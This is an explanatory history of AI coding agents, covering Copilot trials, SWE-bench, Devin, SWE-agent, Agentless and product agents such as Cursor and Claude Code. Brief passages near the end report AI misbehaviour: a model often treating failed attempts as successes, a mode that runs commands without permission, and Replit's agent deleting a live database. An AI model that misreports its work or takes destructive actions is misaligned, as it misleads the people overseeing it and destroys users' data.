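# AI coding agents since 2024: how they changed software work and what that says about automating research

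## From code completion to coding agents: the position at the end of 2023

Coding agents are AI systems that carry out whole programming tasks. Given a request in ordinary language, an agent reads the existing code, changes it, runs the result and keeps correcting it until the work appears finished. The first to draw wide attention appeared in March 2024, but programmers did not adopt them in large numbers until 2025 and 2026. Until then, AI help with programming mostly meant software that suggested the next few lines as a person typed, or chatbots that answered questions about code.

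All of these tools run on a language model, a program that predicts what text is likely to follow a given passage. Companies build one by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its predictions fit an enormous body of existing text, including program code. Code suits this method well because it is repetitive. In 2012 Abram Hindle and colleagues showed, using much simpler statistical models, that Java and C programs are more repetitive and predictable than English prose. The University of Virginia's lecture notes on coding agents, *Historical Foundations*, begin their history with that result.

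### How programmers keep track of changes

A software project is stored in a repository, which is like a folder that holds the project's files and the history of every revision. Many projects keep their repositories on GitHub, a website owned by Microsoft. A programmer saves a change as a commit, which records the change along with its author, the time and a short description. To propose merging the change into the shared version, the programmer opens a pull request. Colleagues then read the code and approve it or ask for changes, a step known as code review.

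Many projects also have a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the right answer. These tests give an AI system a quick signal about whether its change worked. Researchers can also count commits and pull requests, which makes programming easier to measure than most office work.

### One bug, three tools

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of €50 or more. It charges a customer for delivery on an order of exactly €50 because the code checks for "more than 50" instead of "at least 50". A second file, which prints invoices, has the same mistake.

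With a code completion tool, the developer has to find the faulty line herself. She deletes the condition and starts typing a new one, the tool suggests a continuation, and she accepts or ignores it. If she wrote the correct rule in a comment above the line, the suggestion will probably be right. The tool doesn't run any code, and she has to notice the invoice file on her own. GitHub released Copilot, the best-known product of this kind, as a preview in June 2021 and to the public in June 2022.

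With a chat assistant, she pastes in the faulty function, describes the complaint and gets back a corrected version with an explanation. She copies it into the project and runs the tests. A test that compares invoices with checkout totals now fails, so she pastes the error message into the chat. The model is still completing text. The programmer Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the software lays out the conversation as a script with named speakers, which the model continues. The model keeps nothing between turns, so the software resends the whole conversation every time. OpenAI's ChatGPT made this way of working familiar after November 2022. GitHub (2023) released its own version, Copilot Chat, to all Copilot users only on 29 December 2023.

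She can give a coding agent only the customer's complaint. The agent searches the repository for the delivery rule, corrects the condition, adds a test for an order of exactly €50 and runs the suite. When the invoice test fails, the agent reads the error, finds the second file, fixes that too, runs everything again and opens a pull request. She then only has to review it. The online survey *Coding Agents* ranks tools by what a person has to judge, which is each suggestion with completion, each block of code with chat, and the finished pull request with an autonomous agent.

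### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so an agent needs a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that does these things for it. (Many programmers, among them Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, call it a harness.) An OpenAI engineer, Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two parts work together in his company's agent Codex CLI:

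1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request.
2. The model continues this text. Its output is either a message to the user or a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and how to use it, for example a command that runs the tests.
3. If the output is a tool call, the scaffold executes it and captures whatever comes back.
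4. The scaffold adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model, which returns the process to step 2.
5. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

In the shop example, the error message from the failed invoice test is added at step 4 to the text that the model has to continue. Since the text now ends in an invoice error, a likely continuation is a command to open the invoice file. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes getting real results at every step as crucial. The guide reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model chooses the next step, and calls systems in which a programmer has fixed the order "workflows". When the model chooses the steps, errors can compound over many of them, so developers commonly cap the number of rounds.

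The model's context window, the most text it can handle in one call, also limits the loop. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, each of which makes the prompt longer. When the history passes a set length, Codex CLI replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there. Cost is also a problem because the scaffold resends everything each round. The total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, though providers can reuse earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt.

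Willison estimates that a simple version of this takes a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes far more work. The idea predates 2024. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) describes a Google language model that alternated between written reasoning, an action and the result of that action. In a text-based game of household tasks, this method beat systems trained specifically for such games by 34 percentage points. On questions that drew on several Wikipedia passages, it got 27.4% correct, against 29.4% for reasoning without lookups. The researchers examined a sample of the failures by hand and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including cases where the model kept repeating the same step.

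Early attempts to apply the idea to code had similar trouble. Models that received the error message from a failed run improved their programs, but by less than researchers had hoped, according to the University of Virginia notes. When SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, appeared in October 2023, the best model resolved about 2% of them. By the end of 2023 the loop was well known, and the main thing missing seems to have been a model good enough to stay on task while running it.

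### Capability, adoption and speed-up

Claims about AI and programming often conflate capability, adoption and speed-up, which need separate evidence. Capability is what a tool can do when given a task. Adoption is the share of a stated group that uses it. Speed-up here means the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A very capable tool changes little if few people use it, and even a widely adopted tool may save each user only minutes.

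The reference point for capability was Codex, the model behind Copilot. OpenAI later reused the name for its agents. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built the model by further training a GPT model on 159 gigabytes of Python files from public GitHub repositories. To test it, they wrote 164 small programming problems, each describing one function, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. They counted a problem as solved only if the generated code passed all its tests. Similarity to a reference solution would have been a poor measure, because incorrect programs often resemble the reference more closely than correct ones do.

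Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 70.2%. The second figure is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is correct. In a benchmark, the tests do that, but a programmer usually has no test ready for the line she is writing, and Copilot left the choice to her. Writing these single, self-contained functions was also very different from finding a fault in a large project.

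In the 2023 survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 44% of respondents already used AI tools in their development process and another 26% planned to soon (Stack Overflow, *Hype or not?*, 2023). The respondents chose to take part, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they may not represent developers worldwide. The question also covered any AI tool and any amount of use, so the 44% includes people who occasionally asked ChatGPT something.

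### What the experiments on completion tools found

The estimate of speed-up that dominated discussion in 2023 came from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). Three of its four authors worked at Microsoft or GitHub. In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. All the programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, starting from skeleton code and with twelve tests they could see. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

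Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, so the Copilot group took 55.8% less time, a speed-up factor of about 2.3. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 21% to 89% less time, or speed-up factors of about 1.3 to 9. The comparison also left out everyone who failed to finish, so random assignment gives less assurance that the two groups were otherwise alike.

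The bigger worry is that the task was to write a toy server that did not even have to handle network traffic, with no existing code to understand and no colleagues to satisfy. The experiment also did not measure code quality. Peng and colleagues acknowledged these limits, but others repeated the number without them. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), a GitHub-linked paper from that June, built on it to argue for a "large and growing benefit" from Copilot. In November, GitHub's *Universe 2023* (2023) announced natural language as "the new universal programming language".

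Better evidence existed by then, but nobody had published it. Between September 2022 and December 2023, three companies ran randomised trials of Copilot on their own staff. Cui, Demirer and colleagues later analysed the data in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025). At Microsoft and Accenture, a random group of developers got access while the rest waited. At the third company, an unnamed electronics manufacturer, everyone got access within weeks, in random order. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed per week.

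| Company | Trial period | Developers | Change in weekly pull requests among users (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | 1,746 | +27.4% (12.9) |
| Accenture | July – Dec 2023 | 320 | +17.9% (18.7) |
| Electronics manufacturer | Sept – Oct 2023 | 3,054 | +54.0% (42.6) |
| Combined | | 4,867 after exclusions | +26.1% (10.3) |

Only Microsoft's result is clearly distinguishable from zero on its own. The combined estimate is 26% more pull requests, though anything between roughly 6% and 46% fits the data. That gain is about a fifth of the one GitHub found, since taking 55.8% less time means completing about 126% more tasks per hour. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) puts it at about half of GitHub's 55% figure, but that compares an increase in output with a reduction in time. Part of the gap between the two results arises because developers spend much of their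 week on things other than writing code. A later company trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), found developers with AI about 21% faster, which also suggests that the freelancers' experiment was a poor guide to ordinary work.

Cui and colleagues estimated that output rose by 27% to 39%, depending on the measure, among developers newer to Microsoft and by 8% to 13% among long-serving staff, but the estimates were too noisy to establish that the gains differed. Evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a somewhat higher share of pull requests from Copilot users, while at Accenture the success rate for compiling code fell by 17%.

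The trials also show that a tool can speed up work and still go unused by many developers. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%. Across the three companies, about 30% to 40% of developers never tried it, although it was free to them and worked inside the editor they already used.

The 26% is therefore the effect on developers who started using Copilot because of the trial. The researchers in effect calculated it by dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in the share of people using Copilot. Being offered Copilot had a much smaller effect. Before the waiting groups at Microsoft and Accenture got access, developers who had been offered it completed 4.7% more pull requests than those who hadn't, with a standard error of 3.6, so the true effect could have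 been zero. Cui and colleagues advise managers against using those early months to predict later results, because use kept rising. By January 2024, 76% of the developers in Microsoft's original Copilot group had adopted it, as had 64% of those in the waiting group.

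## March to August 2024: the first autonomous coding agents

Developers who used Copilot still had to find the code that needed changing and judge every suggestion themselves. Between March and August 2024, several groups released agents meant to take over that work too. Almost all the early evidence of how good these agents were comes from one benchmark, SWE-bench.

### How SWE-bench works

On GitHub, an issue is a ticket in which someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. In *SWE-bench* (2023), Jimenez, Yang and colleagues turned old issues into test questions for language models. They collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library Matplotlib. They kept only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which left 11,407 candidates.

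They then ran the updated tests for each candidate on the old code and again after adding the human programmer's fix, and kept only candidates where at least one test went from failing to passing. These fail-to-pass tests check whether a fix solves the reported problem. Tests that passed both times, called pass-to-pass tests, check that the fix breaks nothing else. The researchers also dropped tasks that would not install, and tasks whose tests used a function that the human fix had introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, 37% of them from Django.

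The system being tested gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests that decide the result. It must produce a patch, a file listing which lines to remove and add, and it gets credit only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test then succeeds. For the online shop with the faulty delivery rule, a fail-to-pass test would place an order of exactly €50, and a pass-to-pass test might check that the shop still charges for delivery on a €30 order.

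The hard part is often finding the code to change. The average code base has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, the average issue is 195 words long, and the average human fix changes 33 lines. In the original experiments, the models could not explore the code base. A keyword search selected files that resembled the issue, the researchers pasted as many as would fit into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch in a single attempt without running any code.

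Claude 2, the best model, resolved 1.96% of the issues this way. When the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it resolved 4.8%, so poor search was only part of the problem. Raising the limit on pasted code from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) lowered Claude 2's score to 1.22%. More than half of its patches were too badly formed to apply to the code.

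### The launch of Devin

On 12 March 2024 the startup Cognition announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Outlook Business reported that Devin had its own shell (a text window for entering commands), code editor and web browser. A user could describe a project and watch Devin plan it, write the code, look things up online and fix errors. According to Freethink's *Startup unveils “world’s first” complete AI software engineer*, a Bloomberg reporter who tried Devin got a website in five to ten minutes, though Cognition had not explained how the system worked.

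The main result in Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* was that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, about 570 issues. Cognition compared this with 1.96% for earlier models working unaided and 4.80% for models given the right files in advance. Testing on a random sample is a fair way to save money, but a sample this size has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so Devin's score on the full benchmark could plausibly have been anywhere from 11% to 17%. Devin could also run code and try again, while the other models had one attempt and ran nothing, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain was specific to Devin.

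Cognition also claimed that Devin had completed real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and released a video of Devin getting a computer vision model running. In April the programmer Carl Brown disputed this claim on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. He pointed out that the customer had asked for instructions for running the model on a rented Amazon server, and Devin did not deliver them. Some of the bugs Devin fixed in the video were in code it had written itself. Few people could check the claim themselves, because Cognition gave access only to selected users until December 2024.

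### What happened when customers tried it

The best-known independent trial of Devin is reported in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Husain, Flath and Whitaker, three members of Answer.AI, a research company that regularly tests AI tools for developers, gave Devin 20 tasks across new projects, research, and work on existing code. It succeeded at three, failed at 14, and had inconclusive results on the other three.

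Two of the successes came early and were new projects. Devin copied data from the note-taking service Notion into Google Sheets, and it built a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. Later tasks went worse. Devin spent more than a day trying to put several applications on the hosting service Railway in a single deployment, as it had been asked to do, though Railway didn't support this. It also failed to convert an existing Python project to nbdev, a development tool made by people connected to Answer.AI, despite having the documentation. Husain and colleagues were bothered most that they couldn't find a pattern for predicting which tasks would work. A user who can't predict failures has to check everything, which uses up much of the time saved.

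An engineer at Liquid AI reported similar results in *Testing Devin* (2024), after giving Devin ten tasks on a chat application. Devin completed one fully and one partly, at a cost of $212. The one it fully completed was the simplest, writing a stand-in for a database so that tests could run without the real one. The company still kept its subscription. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer explained that he had learnt to expect Devin to do 30–50% of a job. When Devin got stuck testing a complicated function, for example, he found it better to split the function into smaller ones and have Devin test those.

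These trials were small, the testers chose their own tasks, and Devin had changed since its launch. Still, three successes in 20 tasks and one in ten are about what one would expect from Devin's benchmark score of 14%, which was a better guide to its performance than the phrase "AI software engineer".

### SWE-agent and the idea of an agent-computer interface

Researchers at Princeton, including several who had created SWE-bench, soon published an agent that anyone could inspect. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) observed that programmers use editors that colour the code, underline mistakes and jump to definitions, rather than a bare command line. They argued that a language model needs its own tools because its weaknesses differ from a person's. They used the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands available to a model together with the format of the computer's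 replies.

A person can skim past irrelevant output, for instance, but a model has to process all of it, and the clutter can make its answers worse. Standard Linux commands easily produce thousands of lines. They also tend to succeed silently, so that after changing a file a model needs another command to see what happened. SWE-agent runs on top of the ordinary Linux shell and adds a few simpler commands:

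- For searching, `find_file` looks for a file by name, `search_dir` looks for a piece of text throughout a folder and `search_file` looks within one file. If there are more than 50 results, the model gets none of them and a suggestion to search for something more specific.
- For viewing, `open` shows 100 numbered lines of a file, along with how many lines lie above and below. The model can move this window with `scroll_up` and `scroll_down` or jump to a line with `goto`.
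- For editing, `edit` replaces a range of lines and immediately shows the result. A program first checks the new code for basic errors such as wrong indentation. If it finds one, SWE-agent cancels the edit and shows the model the error, the code as it would have looked and the original.

SWE-agent also shortens the history. It keeps the last five replies from the computer in full and reduces each older one to a single line.

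With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of all 2,294 issues, at an average cost of $1.59 per resolved issue. The same model had resolved 1.31% in the old one-attempt set-up. SWE-agent's score was within the margin of error of Devin's. The team released the system for free on 2 April, three weeks after Devin's launch, and the paper describing it followed in May.

To find out where the gain came from, Yang and colleagues turned to SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained bug fixes. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.7% of these in one attempt, 11.0% as an agent with only the Linux shell and 18.0% with the full interface. So the loop itself brought the largest gain, and better tools added seven points. (The paper's headline figure of 10.7 points compares SWE-agent with a shell-only agent that had not seen a worked example, while SWE-agent had.) They then removed or changed one feature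 at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent, with GPT-4 Turbo | Issues resolved on SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|
| Full version | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No error check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

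One percentage point is only three issues here, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The larger ones are more convincing. The oddest result is that stepping through search matches one at a time, as people do in a text editor, was worse than having no search commands at all. The model tended to look at every match until it ran out of money or room in the prompt.

The interface did not make up for a weak model. Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder also performed poorly, in some cases because the context window was too small for a long session. Even GPT-4 Turbo had trouble recovering from mistakes. An attempt to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21, and the researchers doubted that a bigger budget would help much.

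### One issue from report to patch

One of the runs that Yang and colleagues published in full concerns Requests, a Python library that programs use to fetch things from the web. Every web request names a method, such as GET for fetching a page. A user reported that if a program supplied GET as raw bytes instead of ordinary text, Requests converted it wrongly, adding Python's notation for bytes (a letter b and a pair of quotation marks) to the word. The server did not recognise this method and returned a "not found" error. The user named the file, `sessions.py`, and quoted the faulty line.

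SWE-agent first ran `find_file`, which returned two matches. One was in a folder of automatically generated copies, so it opened the other. The viewer showed the first 100 of 671 lines, which did not include the faulty line. SWE-agent searched the file for the name of the conversion function, found it on line 428 and jumped there. It then replaced that line with four: a comment, a check for whether the method was in bytes, a line to decode it properly if it was, and the original conversion.

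Next, SWE-agent wrote and ran a small script that sent a request with the method in bytes. The server returned code 200, which means success. SWE-agent then deleted the script and submitted the patch, after ten commands in all. The patch passed the benchmark's tests.

A careful reviewer would still have objected that the agent ran its script only after making the change, so it never confirmed that the script would have failed before. The reviewer would also have pointed out that Requests already had a function for exactly this conversion. The human programmer changed one line to use that function. The agent's version works but repeats code from elsewhere in the library, and the benchmark doesn't penalize the duplication.

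In another successful run, the agent searched for the text "--notes", which the search program treated as a command option and rejected. The agent repeated the command and got the same error before trying "notes". Its instructions included a warning that a failed command would fail again unless changed.

### OpenHands and Agentless

Devin also inspired an open-source imitation, OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) describes a platform built by more than 188 contributors. Its main agent can run shell commands and Python code and use a web browser, all inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment where mistakes can't damage anything outside. The agent borrows SWE-agent's tools for editing files but relies less on special commands, because its developers reasoned that a model that can write code can do most things that way. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it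 resolved 26% of SWE-bench Lite. The same agent could also handle web browsing and general questions without changes to its instructions.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether any of this autonomy was necessary. They thought the models of the time were bad at choosing their own next step. A run could last 30 or 40 turns, and one misleading result early on could spoil everything after it. Their system, Agentless, still uses a language model at each stage, but the order of the stages is fixed (in Anthropic's terms it is a workflow):

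1. To find the fault, the model first sees only the issue and a list of the project's files, and picks the most suspicious ones. A separate text search adds others. The model then sees an outline of those files, and finally the full code of the parts it has picked out, from which it chooses the places to edit.
2. The model writes 40 different patches, ten for each of four guesses about where to edit.
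3. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. Agentless keeps one that does so on the original code, runs the patches against it and the project's existing tests, and drops those that do worst. Of the remainder, it submits the patch that the model produced most often.

All three research teams reported results on SWE-bench Lite with the same model, GPT-4o, or had them reported by others:

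| System | Who decides the next step | Issues resolved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | The model | 18.3% | $2.53 |
| OpenHands | The model | 22.0% | $1.72 |
| Agentless | Fixed in advance | 32.0% | $0.70 |

The comparison with the agents isn't quite like for like, because Agentless chose from 40 patches while the agents submitted the result of a single run. Xia and colleagues measured how much this choice contributed. Taking the most common patch without running any tests resolved 25.7%. Adding the project's existing tests brought this to 27.0%, and adding the generated tests to 32.0%. The generated tests helped even though they were crude. Of the 213 that seemed to reproduce the bug, only 94 correctly showed that the human fix worked. If Agentless had always picked a correct patch when it had one, it would have resolved 42%. Much of its advantage therefore came from making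 many attempts and having a simple way to compare them, but even the version without tests did better than OpenHands or SWE-agent.

Some closed commercial agents scored higher, up to 43%. They did particularly well compared with Agentless on issues that gave no clue about where the fault lay, where freedom to search should matter most. Agentless showed that, with mid-2024 models, the drawbacks of giving the model control of every step outweighed the benefits on most of these bug fixes, but it did not show that the loop was a bad idea.

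Later results suggest that the loop matters more than the special interface. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported that mini-SWE-agent, an agent written in 100 lines of Python, resolved 65% of a human-checked version of the benchmark. It gives the model a plain shell and none of SWE-agent's special commands. The most likely explanation is that models had become good enough at using ordinary tools and recovering from their own errors to manage without those commands. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) also treats agent-computer interfaces as temporary, but because it proposes redesigning software itself so that machines can use it directly.

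### Leaked answers, weak tests and SWE-bench Verified

As scores rose, researchers examined the benchmark issues more closely. Xia and colleagues read all 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite and found that 4.3% contained the exact patch, usually because the person reporting the bug had also worked out the fix. Another 9.7% described every step of the solution in words. However, 10% left out essential information, such as the exact wording of an error message required by the tests, and 5% suggested a fix that would have misled the system.

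Removing the issues with exact patches, missing information or misleading advice left 249. Scores changed little, with Agentless going from 32.0% to 33.7% and SWE-agent with GPT-4o from 18.3% to 18.1%, and the order of the systems stayed much the same. The effects of leaked answers and impossible questions seem to have roughly cancelled out, so rankings from 2024 are more trustworthy than the individual questions.

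Leakage through training data is harder to rule out. The issues and their fixes are all public, so a model trained on GitHub may have seen them. Jimenez and colleagues compared issues from before and after the start of 2023 and found little difference for most models. Yang and colleagues found no clear trend by year either. These results are reassuring about the models of the time, but they are weak evidence about later models, whose training data could include every answer in the benchmark.

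Weak tests also inflate scores, because a wrong or incomplete patch can pass them. The run with the repeated "--notes" search may be an example. The task was to fix a code-checking tool that ignored reminders marked only with punctuation, such as "???". The agent's patch passed the tests, but its rule for where a marker ends was different from the one in the human fix. Yang and colleagues warned that this might have side effects the tests don't catch. Jimenez and colleagues had said from the start that passing tests was not enough to show code was reliable, and that models' code was often less thorough and harder to read than people's.

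OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), published on 13 August, dealt with part of this. OpenAI wanted the benchmark for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, which counted autonomous software work as one sign of risk. Professional developers reviewed tasks to check whether the description was clear, the tests were fair and the problem could be solved from the information given. This review produced a set of 500 tasks. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), the main faults it addressed were vague descriptions, tests that accepted only one particular solution, and environments that were difficult to set up.

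All of these faults make a benchmark too hard, so removing them raises scores. SWE-agent with GPT-4o resolved 18.3% of Lite and 23.2% of Verified, while Agentless resolved 32.0% of Lite and 38.8% of Verified. A chart that starts with Claude 2's 1.96% on the full benchmark and ends with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49% on Verified in October 2024 therefore exaggerates how much the models improved. Part of the rise comes from using agents instead of single attempts, and part from easier questions. The review also left the answers available on GitHub.

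Verified nevertheless became the standard score to report when announcing new models, and it lost its usefulness as scores rose. The research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch runs only the 484 of 500 tasks that work on its own computers. It substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so its scores from before and after then may differ for reasons unrelated to the models. The SWE-bench team has moved on to harder tests. CodeClash, from November 2025, gives models a goal instead of a defined task, and ProgramBench, from May 2026, requires them to build working software from scratch.

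## August 2024 to mid-2025: agents inside everyday programming tools

The agents of early 2024 were research systems or, like Devin, products that few people could get. Between August 2024 and mid-2025, companies put agents into the editors, command lines and websites where people already wrote software. Several of the first agents in these tools relied on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### A model that worked better in a loop

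Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. Willison noted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) that it ran twice as fast as Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model, at a fifth of the price. Anthropic also tested both models internally on fixing bugs and adding features in open-source projects, giving them a written description and the necessary tools. Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Opus 38%.

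On 22 October Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, with the same price and speed. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports that it scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 33.4% for the June version. The table lists scores from Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* on SWE-bench Verified and on the 164 short Python functions that OpenAI wrote in 2021 to test Codex.

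| Model | Announced | Short functions | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 75.9% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 84.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 92.0% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 88.1% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | 93.7% | 49.0% |

The upgrade to Sonnet raised its score by less than two points on tests of writing short functions, but by almost 16 on tests of resolving whole software issues. People who chatted with both versions preferred the new one for coding only 52% of the time. So the upgrade was barely noticeable in conversation, and most of its benefit came when the model had tools and could keep working on a task.

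Anthropic used the same scaffold for all these SWE-bench tests, so better tools can't explain the differences between its models, although it had tuned the scaffold for the newest one. The set-up still affected scores a lot. Princeton's HAL team, which runs its own agent tests, got only 38% from the October model.

Anthropic's engineers read through the attempts and found that the upgraded Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried different solutions instead of repeating the same mistake. GPT-4 Turbo had struggled to do this in SWE-agent.

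Reinforcement learning is one way to teach a model such habits. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. Code suits this method because tests can do the scoring. OpenAI (2025) used it on real programming tasks to train codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, to run tests repeatedly until they passed. The method takes a lot of computing. When the editor company Cursor later trained a model to use its tools, it had to run hundreds of thousands of separate coding environments at once, according to a passage Willison quoted in October 2025. Claude's scores are what we would expect from similar training, but we can't tell from the scores alone how Anthropic achieved them.

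### The products and their launch dates

Cursor, an editor based on Microsoft's free VS Code, moved towards agents in stages. In mid-2024 it added Composer, which Cursor's *Changelog* described as an experimental feature for editing several files at once. Version 0.40 turned Composer on for all paying users, and a user's bug report, *New Chat UX broken*, suggests that this version was in use by the end of August. On 24 November, Cursor released an "early version" of an agent that could choose which files to read and enter commands in the terminal, according to *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* (2024). Cursor made the agent the default a few versions later, according to its *Agent is ready and UI refresh*.

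Two other companies aimed partly at people who couldn't program. Replit, a website for writing and running code, opened Replit Agent to its subscribers in September 2024. In a demonstration, its chief executive asked for an app showing local points of interest and got a working map, according to The Decoder's *First users praise Replit's new AI coding assistant*. The agent also installed the software the app needed and put the app online. Replit's launch post, Palmer's *Introducing Replit Agent*, advised users to treat the agent as "alpha" software, meaning an early and unreliable version.

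StackBlitz, a struggling startup that made a browser-based code editor, launched Bolt.new on 3 October 2024. Users typed a description of an app into a box and watched it take shape. Since 2021 StackBlitz had been able to run server software inside the user's own browser. The agent's code could therefore run immediately, without a rented machine for each user, and the agent could see the resulting errors, as Evil Martians' *bolt.new from StackBlitz* explains. (Evil Martians is a contractor that helped to build StackBlitz's platform.)

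On 13 November 2024, Codeium released Windsurf, another editor derived from VS Code, with an agent in its side panel. Codeium's main idea was that the agent should also keep track of what developers were doing, so they could write a delicate part themselves and then hand the work back without explaining what had changed. The launch post, *Windsurf Launch* (2024), is now on the website of Cognition, which makes Devin and later acquired Windsurf.

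GitHub's chief executive announced an agent mode for Copilot on 6 February 2025, in a post reproduced in TestingCatalog's *New Agent Mode in GitHub Copilot lets developers delegate coding tasks*. At first the agent mode worked only in a test version of VS Code. On 19 May GitHub began extending it to other editors, including Xcode and Eclipse. According to The Letter Two's *The New GitHub Copilot Agent Doesn’t Just Help You Code* (2025), GitHub released a separate Copilot coding agent the same day to customers on two of its more expensive plans. This agent works on GitHub's servers.

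Anthropic released its own terminal-based agent, Claude Code, as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison noted in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) that this was Anthropic's first "reasoning" model. Such models can write out long working before they answer. Anthropic reported in its own *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that the agent had finished, in a single pass, tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more, but the company didn't say how often.

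OpenAI followed with Codex CLI, also for the terminal, on 16 April 2025 and a cloud agent named Codex on 16 May (Visual Studio Magazine, *The Return of Codex AI as an Agent*, 2025). Google announced its cloud agent, Jules, four days later.

### How a product agent handles a request

Suppose the developer of the online shop asks one of these agents to stop charging for delivery on orders of exactly €50.

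**Finding the files.** In Copilot Edits, which GitHub announced in October 2024, she would have had to list the relevant files herself. Copilot's agent mode searches the code on its own, and by March 2025 GitHub (2025) was showing users which searches it had run. Windsurf's agent can list folders, search for exact words, and run a search that uses a language model to identify relevant code. This helps when the charge is named "shipping" in the invoice file and "delivery" in the checkout file. Codex also reads a file named `AGENTS.md`, where the developer can explain how the project is organised and which commands run its tests.

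To edit code, the model has to specify its change precisely enough for ordinary software to apply it. SWE-agent had used line numbers, which shift whenever an earlier edit adds or removes lines. Anthropic's engineers tried several methods for their SWE-bench agent and found it most reliable to have the model quote the old text and supply the new text. The tool makes the edit only if the old text appears exactly once in the file. If the condition "more than 50" appears twice, the model gets an error message and has to quote a longer passage. In GitHub's Copilot Edits, a large model proposes the change and a second system, designed for speed, writes it into the files. In both Cursor and Copilot, the developer can review the changes in the editor.

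**Asking permission.** To run the shop's tests, the agent has to run a command on the developer's computer, and a bad command could delete her files. Copilot's agent mode therefore suggests a command and asks her to run it. But constant requests are tiresome, and people who approve dozens of harmless commands may stop reading the requests. Cursor 0.44 offered a "Yolo Mode" in which the agent runs commands without asking. By March 2025, Copilot could automatically start a project's build tasks (the routine steps that turn code into a working program) unless the user turned this off.

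**Running tests.** Version 0.44 of Cursor gave its agent the warnings from automatic code checkers and each command's exit code, a number that signals whether the command succeeded. Getting the tests to pass can take many rounds. Anthropic's published example took 12 steps, but many successful runs took hundreds. On SWE-bench, where the model can't see the tests that decide whether it passed, Anthropic's model often treated failed attempts as successes, sometimes because it had fixed a symptom and left the underlying fault.

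A checkpoint is a saved copy of the project from before a change. If the agent fixes the checkout but garbles the invoices, the developer can go back without losing everything. Cursor kept checkpoints even after the user restarted the editor, and Copilot let users undo the agent's last file edit without undoing earlier ones. Replit also used checkpoints for billing, according to Plushcap's (2024) summary of the company's December announcement. Restoring the code does not by itself undo what a command did elsewhere, such as to a live database like the one Replit's agent deleted in July 2025.

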